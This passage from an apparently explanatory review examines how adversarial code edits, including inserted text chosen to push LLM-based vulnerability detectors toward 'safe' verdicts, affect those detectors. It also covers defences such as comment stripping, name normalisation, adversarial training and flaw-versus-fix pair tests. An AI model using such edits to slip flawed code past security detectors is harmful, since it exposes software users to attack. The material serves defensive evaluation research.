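| Model | Flaws found, of 5,000 | False alarms on 500 safe functions |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder, 32 billion parameters | 1,121 → 1,179 | 55 → 48 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 1,552 → 1,685 | 84 → 90 |
| CodeAstra, 7 billion | 3,454 → 3,457 | 350 → 317 |

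Llama's 133 extra detections are an increase of 8.6%, or 2.7 points of recall. Sun and colleagues treat such shifts as a drawback of stripping because they change the detector's behaviour unpredictably. But Qwen and CodeAstra found at least as many flaws with fewer false alarms, so stripping did them no harm on these figures. Individual verdicts may still have changed in both directions without showing up in the totals.

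The shift was smaller in models fine-tuned for the task. Curto (2025), in *AI-Driven Software Security*, fine-tuned five models, including Llama 3 and CodeBERT, on BigVul and DiverseVul, with and without code comments. Removing comments changed the F1 for detecting vulnerable functions by at most 1.2 points. It also helped four of the five models locate flawed lines in BigVul, where the share of functions with a flawed line among the ten lines that received the most attention rose by 4 to 7 points. Part of that gain comes simply from having fewer lines to rank.

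Normalising names lowers performance a little more. Gonçalves (2025), in *Robustness of AI Models in Software Vulnerability Detection*, adversarially fine-tuned a Llama 3.2 model with 1.23 billion parameters and then replaced all variable and function names with generic ones before detection. On edited code, F1 fell from 65% to 63% and accuracy from 65% to 64%. The test set held about 1,000 functions, so the drop in accuracy amounts to about ten functions and could be chance. Gonçalves warns that the loss can be much larger if the defender normalises names only at detection time, because the code then looks unlike the model's training data. The Llama model had already trained on normalised code, which probably kept the loss small. The thesis doesn't report the hardened model's score on clean code, so it doesn't show how much adversarial fine-tuning itself lowered performance.

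### Why robustness can lower accuracy or raise it

The usual theory of a trade-off between accuracy and robustness starts from cues that predict the label but that an attacker can change. Suppose a detector has two independent cues for each function. The code's behaviour, as far as the detector can work it out, predicts the right label 70% of the time. The names in the code predict it 85% of the time, because some projects have both more flaws and their own naming habits.

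A detector achieves its best accuracy on clean code, 85%, by following the names whenever the cues disagree. An attacker who can rename everything makes the names indicate the wrong label every time, and that detector's accuracy falls to 0%. A detector that ignores names scores 70% in both cases. Robustness therefore lowers accuracy on clean code by 15 points, and no training method can avoid this loss unless the cues change.

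How much accuracy a detector loses through hardening depends on how well it can detect vulnerabilities from the code itself. If the code cue were right 95% of the time, the detector would rely on it anyway and lose nothing by ignoring names. People can disagree about whether a heavily altered image still shows the same thing, but renaming a function clearly doesn't change whether it is vulnerable. The trade-off in vulnerability detection therefore reflects the weakness of current detectors.

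Some of the measured drop in performance may also come from labelling errors. If the names predict which harmless functions a dataset wrongly labels "vulnerable", a detector that ignores names will score lower on the test set without becoming worse at finding flaws.

Edited training data can also raise clean accuracy, especially when there is little data. Suppose half of the training functions are vulnerable, and 10,000 words unrelated to security each appear in ten functions. Each word has a 1 in 1,024 chance of appearing only in vulnerable functions, so about ten of the words will look like perfect signs of a flaw. If each word appeared in 20 functions, the chance would be about one in a million, and there would probably be no such words. Renamed copies have a similar effect because they keep a function's label while replacing its words. The detector loses only cues that would have failed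 on new code, so its accuracy goes up.

Hardening therefore lowers the clean score when it removes cues that also hold in the test data, and raises it when it removes patterns that occur in the training data by chance. Any real dataset contains both. This may be why adversarial training raised the clean score of Ramakrishnan and colleagues' models on one Python dataset, while ZigZag had mixed effects on four detectors that shared the same training programs.

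### Computing time

For the slice-based detector, Li, Tang and colleagues report the following times on a computer with two consumer graphics cards:

| Version | Training | Detection, per example |
|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 2.5 hours | 0.029 seconds |
| Data augmentation | 4.7 hours | 0.029 seconds |
| ZigZag | 11.5 hours | 0.032 seconds |

ZigZag takes 4.6 times as long to train as the undefended detector, but this training happens only once. Using two classifiers instead of one adds about 10% to the time needed to check each example. Voting needs no extra training, but the detector must run once for every copy.

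With larger models, the search for attacks takes most of the computing time. Sun and colleagues needed about 20 hours on one Nvidia H100 processor to search for attacks on the 32-billion-parameter Qwen model using a single kind of edit. Proper adversarial training would repeat the search as the model changed. At that rate, five kinds of edit would take 100 hours a round, and ten rounds would take about six weeks on one processor, not counting the training. Sun and colleagues' defence used a single round and a model a quarter the size of the 32-billion-parameter one.

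Training time also limits the evidence. Gonçalves trained and tested on 10,000 functions from a dataset of more than 300,000 because fine-tuning on all of them would have taken too long.

### Robustness that means nothing

A detector that flags every function resists every edit and is useless, and not every robustness score catches the trick.

The hypothetical test set from the first section has 100 vulnerable and 900 safe functions. The undefended detector flags 70 of the vulnerable functions on clean code and 35 under attack, with 90 false alarms in both cases, so its F1 falls from 54% to 31%. If the defended version flags all 1,000 functions, its attack success rate is 0% and its recall is 100%. The restored share calculated from recall is (100 − 35) ÷ (70 − 35), or 186%. But its F1 is only 18%, so the restored share calculated from F1 is −57%.

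An attack success rate needs to be reported with the detector's recall and false-positive rate on clean code. GPT-5-mini, the most resistant of the six models that Sun and colleagues tested, flagged 41% of all vulnerable functions when the attacker could pick the most effective edit. But it also flagged 54% of unedited safe functions, so it was less likely to flag a vulnerable function edited by an attacker than an unedited safe one.

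A detector may also have learned to flag the edits themselves, which a low false-positive rate on clean code wouldn't reveal. Sun and colleagues applied their edits to the safe functions too, and every function that a model had called safe was still called safe. They present this as evidence that the attack causes only missed flaws. It doesn't show that the models ignore the edits, because the attack text was chosen to push answers towards "safe". They also ran this check only on undefended models, not on the hardened Llama, which may have learned to treat inserted text as a warning.

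Measuring only recall can make an attack seem to improve a detector. Lekssays and colleagues found that edits to PrimeVul functions raised their detector's recall but lowered its precision.

### Telling a flaw from its fix

A more demanding test is whether the detector's answer changes when the flaw is repaired. Risse and Böhme retrieved the repaired version of each vulnerable Devign function from the project histories of FFmpeg and the machine emulator QEMU. Their dataset, VulnPatchPairs, has 26,200 functions, half vulnerable and half repaired. The two versions of a function usually share most of their names, layout and comments, so these cues give a detector little help in telling them apart.

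They trained their six transformers on the standard data and again on the pairs, and tested each version on both. The table gives accuracy:

| Detector | Standard training, standard test | Standard training, pairs test | Pairs training, pairs test | Pairs training, standard test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UniXcoder | 69.3% | 41.4% | 61.6% | 54.6% |
| CoTexT | 67.3% | 50.3% | 60.7% | 57.5% |
| GraphCodeBERT | 65.5% | 34.2% | 59.6% | 54.6% |
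| CodeBERT | 65.1% | 29.4% | 57.1% | 54.8% |
| VulBERTa | 63.9% | 52.7% | 60.2% | 56.4% |
| PLBart | 63.3% | 52.4% | 59.8% | 57.2% |
| **Average** | **65.7%** | **43.4%** | **59.8%** | **55.9%** |

The detectors with standard training averaged 43.4% on the pairs, where guessing would score 50%. On a balanced test, accuracy equals half of (1 + recall − false-positive rate), so these detectors flagged repaired functions about 13 percentage points more often than vulnerable ones. The two with the lowest standard scores, VulBERTa and PLBart, did best on the pairs.

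CoTexT flags almost every function. On the pairs, its recall was 100%, its accuracy 50.3% and its F1 66.7%, the highest F1 of the six detectors. The paper reports a false-positive rate of 82.3%, but the other figures imply one near 100%. Flagging every function in a balanced test gives an F1 of 66.7%, while the detectors trained on pairs averaged only 64.9%. F1 is therefore much less useful for detecting empty robustness here than when flaws are rare.

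Training on pairs raised accuracy on the pairs to 59.8%, which is better than chance but still poor. The gain didn't carry over to the standard test, where these detectors scored 55.9%. That is only about two points better than always answering "not vulnerable", since about 54% of the functions in the standard data are safe. Risse and Böhme nonetheless call the score notably better than random guessing.

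Wrong labels explain only part of this. By Risse and Böhme's manual check, between 23% and 32% of the functions labelled vulnerable have no flaw. Both versions in such a pair are safe, so a perfect detector would match only one of the two labels and score between 84% and 88.5% overall. Random label errors pull scores towards 50% but can't push them below it.

Function length is a likely reason for the results below chance. Bian, Li and colleagues (2026) found in *Mitigating fix reversal* that CodeBERT, UniXcoder, GraphCodeBERT and CodeT5 all gave the repaired version a higher probability of being vulnerable than the original in most PrimeVul pairs. Fixes often add a check, and the repaired function is longer in 81.1% of the training pairs. Longer functions are also more often vulnerable in this dataset, with the rate rising from 0.27% in the shortest fifth to 9.38% in the longest. Ranking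 functions by length alone separates vulnerable from safe ones about as well as fine-tuned CodeBERT does.

To separate the effect of length from that of content, Bian and colleagues padded the vulnerable version with wordless comments until it was as long as the repaired one. Suppose a detector gives a vulnerable function a 0.40 probability of being vulnerable, the padded copy 0.55 and the repaired version 0.50. At equal length, the vulnerable code scores 0.05 higher than the repaired code. But the extra length adds 0.15, so the repaired version still scores 0.10 above the original. In one real pair, from the ZIP-reading code of the SerenityOS operating system, padding alone pushed CodeBERT's score over the threshold for flagging code as vulnerable.

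This shortcut can also produce robustness that doesn't come from recognising vulnerabilities. Harmless comments and dead code make a function longer, so a detector that relies on length becomes more likely to flag it. Inserting them would rarely hide a flaw, and the detector would look robust to insertions because of the same reliance on length that makes it flag repaired code.

Bian and colleagues built CFVul to defend against the shortcut. It reads the whole function in overlapping windows, because the usual models cut off after 510 tokens and may miss the fix. The classifier also receives the function's length as a separate input. In training, the vulnerable and fixed versions of a function get the same length value, and the loss rewards a higher probability for the vulnerable one. At detection time, CFVul averages the probabilities over several fixed lengths. It ranked the vulnerable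 version higher in 59.4% of PrimeVul pairs, better than the existing methods they compared. Where the fix lengthened the function by more than 15%, CFVul ranked 48.4% of pairs correctly, up from 25.8% for CodeBERT but still no better than chance.

### Detectors trained on flaws and fixes

The highest pair scores come from *VISION*, which trains a graph network on functions and minimally edited copies with the opposite label. For one type of flaw, missing input validation, accuracy on pairs rose from 4.5% to 95.8% and overall accuracy from 51.8% to 97.8%.

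The make-up of the data weakens this result considerably. The benchmark starts from 13,349 safe and 429 vulnerable functions in PrimeVul, and GPT-4o-mini wrote the counterpart of each, so it wrote 97% of the vulnerable functions and 3% of the safe ones. Answering "vulnerable" to anything in GPT-4o-mini's style, the shortcut that Jung and colleagues' rewrites left open, would be right on 96.9% of the benchmark. If the test functions have the same make-up, the reported scores don't show that the network recognises the flaw. A test on real fixes written by programmers would show whether it does.

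*PatchCon* (2026) trains with a contrastive loss that uses the real repaired version of a function as a hard negative, a similar-looking example that the model must learn to represent differently. On pairs from the Linux kernel, this improved both ordinary scores and accuracy on pairs. It also did best among the models compared on kernel flaws made public after the training data ended. The paper recommends reporting separate results for test pairs whose CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) number, the public identifier of a known flaw, doesn't occur in training. Otherwise a detector may score well because it has already seen the same flaw, or its fix, elsewhere in the code.

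These methods teach a detector to react to a fix, while behaviour-preserving edits test whether it ignores irrelevant changes. *Do Fine-Tuned LLMs Understand Vulnerabilities?* tests both by applying seven kinds of edit to a test set of vulnerable and repaired functions, and to another with unrelated safe functions. To pass, a detector must still label an edited vulnerable function "vulnerable" and an edited repaired one "not vulnerable", so it cannot pass by flagging everything. However, none of the models in the study had been hardened against such edits.

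For detectors that did, the evidence is indirect. Li, Tang and colleagues collected vulnerable programs and their repaired versions, so many of the safe examples in ZigZag's test are fixes. The hardened slice-based detector's clean F1 of 92.0 suggests that it could often tell repaired programs from vulnerable ones. But much of the data is synthetic, and they didn't score the two versions of a program as a pair. Sun and colleagues report no test of whether their hardened Llama stops flagging a program once its flaw is repaired.
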